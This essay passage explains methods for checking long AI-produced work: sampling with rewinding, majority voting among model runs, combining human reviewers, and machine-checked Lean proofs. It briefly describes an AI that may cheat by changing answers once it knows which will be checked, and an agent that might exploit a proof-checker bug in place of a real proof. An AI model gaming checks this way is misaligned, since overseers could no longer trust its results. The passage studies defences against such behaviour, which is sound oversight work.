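Sampling works much better if some wrong steps don't change the result. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the answers it relies on changes. Because human judgment is prone to error, the paper treats robustness as a natural requirement for any result built on many human answers. It also suggests that people could make tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

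Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use robustness to check the work of an AI system that may be cheating. Suppose a result depends on thousands of small human judgments, but would stay the same if up to 1% of them changed. The system predicts how a person would answer each question and proves that the result follows from those answers. If the result is false, more than 1% of the predicted answers must be wrong. A person who answers about 300 randomly chosen questions will then have a 95% chance of finding a wrong prediction.

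The AI model must not be able to change its answers after learning which ones the person will check, so the checker saves a copy of the model once it has settled on its answers and restores that copy before each question. In a test with up to 67 million questions, the checker needed to look up only about 76, though a small program that recognised handwritten digits stood in for the person.

Guan and colleagues also treat the human's answer as correct by definition, so a reviewer who overlooks a fault counts as right. If reviewers miss a quarter of the wrong answers at random, the sample has to grow from 300 to about 400, a modest increase. A fault that every reviewer would miss is more serious, because no sample is large enough to reveal it. Even with great care, the method can't work for all tasks that aren't robust, because earlier research proved that efficient checking is impossible for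 arbitrary computations of this kind. An agent's work often isn't robust, because one command can delete the results of all the others.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand a sample of the work, instead of checking a sample of the steps. Independent auditors would select a piece of AI research or development and ask those responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If nobody on the team understood an important aspect, the team would have to stop work on that piece until someone did. Each piece could include hundreds of changes, so these audits might reveal problems in how steps fit together. They would not measure how many faulty steps reviewers had missed, and Bodkin and colleagues have not yet shown that the audits reduce errors.

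### Voting among AI runs

Having an AI do each step several times and accepting the most common answer can also lower the number of faults. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would be expected to fail after about 100 moves.

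The researchers gave each move to a fresh run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model for 2025. Each run received the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The program collected answers until one led every other by three votes, then passed the new position to the next run.

If a run is right with probability p, and all the wrong runs agree on the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead is:

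1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, a model that is wrong on 1% of its votes makes about one mistake in a million steps and has a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. If it is wrong on 0.1% of its votes, the chance is 99.9%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical for very long jobs. The system made every move in the puzzle correctly.

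The calculation assumes that mistakes on the same step are independent, which was not quite true. If they were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the problem, probably because they were a sign that the model had become confused. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

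Voting makes errors more likely at any step where the model is usually wrong. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer the rest, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the related argument that if an AI is verified by another AI that shares its weaknesses, measured safety can look stable while real errors increase.

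The puzzle was also unusually suitable because the researchers supplied the strategy, every position had one correct next move, and two answers agreed only if they were identical. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet known which important problems people can split into steps this simple. For most work, someone would also have to decide which answers count as equivalent, since two good programmers, for example, rarely write the same line of code.

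People can combine their judgments too, but this takes much more work. If five reviewers each missed a quarter of the faults and any one of them could reject a step, all five would miss only about 0.1% of faults, the rate the 5,000-step job requires. But if each reviewer also wrongly rejected 2% of sound steps, at random and independently of the others, there would be about 475 false alarms instead of the 99 from one reviewer, and the review would take 111 hours. The 0.1% also depends on the reviewers' misses being independent. They were not independent in di Biase and colleagues' experiment, where 27 of 28 people missed the same fault.

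### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but there are so many steps that mathematicians use software such as Lean. People or AI systems write proofs in Lean, which is a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks them.

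On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A person spending 15 seconds on each line would need about 70,000 hours to read it. If one line in a million were wrong, the proof would contain about 17 errors, and a reader who missed a quarter of them would leave about four undetected.

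The day after the release, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had established four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
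- The proof is valid according to several independent checkers.

Only the first of these requires people to judge the mathematics, and the statement is short. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) quotes it in two lines of code, which build on other Mathlib definitions that experts have examined. The fastest checker Sutherland ran checked the complete proof in three and a quarter minutes.

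A human reader can slip at every line of a proof, so a longer proof means more missed errors. The compounding formula does not apply in the usual way to a proof checker's kernel, because the kernel treats every line by the same rules. Unless the proof triggers a bug in the kernel or the computer malfunctions, the kernel misses no errors, however long the proof is. Reviewers can then focus on the statement being proved and the checker, neither of which grows with the length of the proof.

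Both still need careful checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks right but isn't. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. An obvious Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement like this has no valid proof, but a true statement that is weaker than the intended one could pass every automatic check.

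In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of those did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem was only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

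Some theorem statements are so long that people checking them may again miss errors. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. When the Xena post about it appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. If one line in 1,000 were wrong, and people caught errors at the same rate as the reviewer in the 5,000-step example, they would miss one or two. The proof gives some protection, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove. The Xena post calls this by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

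Lean's kernel can have bugs too. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean's developers published accounts of two episodes in August 2026 alone. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, but has not seen one try without being told to.

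Lean's developers recommend running several checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner supervised AI models in building a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so there is a second version in another programming language. According to de Moura, the same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

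Most of what agents do has no statement that a computer could check in this way. A proof can show that a program sorts a list correctly because everyone agrees what sorting means. To prove that an agent's 5,000 commands did what the user wanted, someone would first have to write down what that was, including everything the agent should leave alone. A person would then have to check that description, and might overlook something missing from it, as Ought's judges did.
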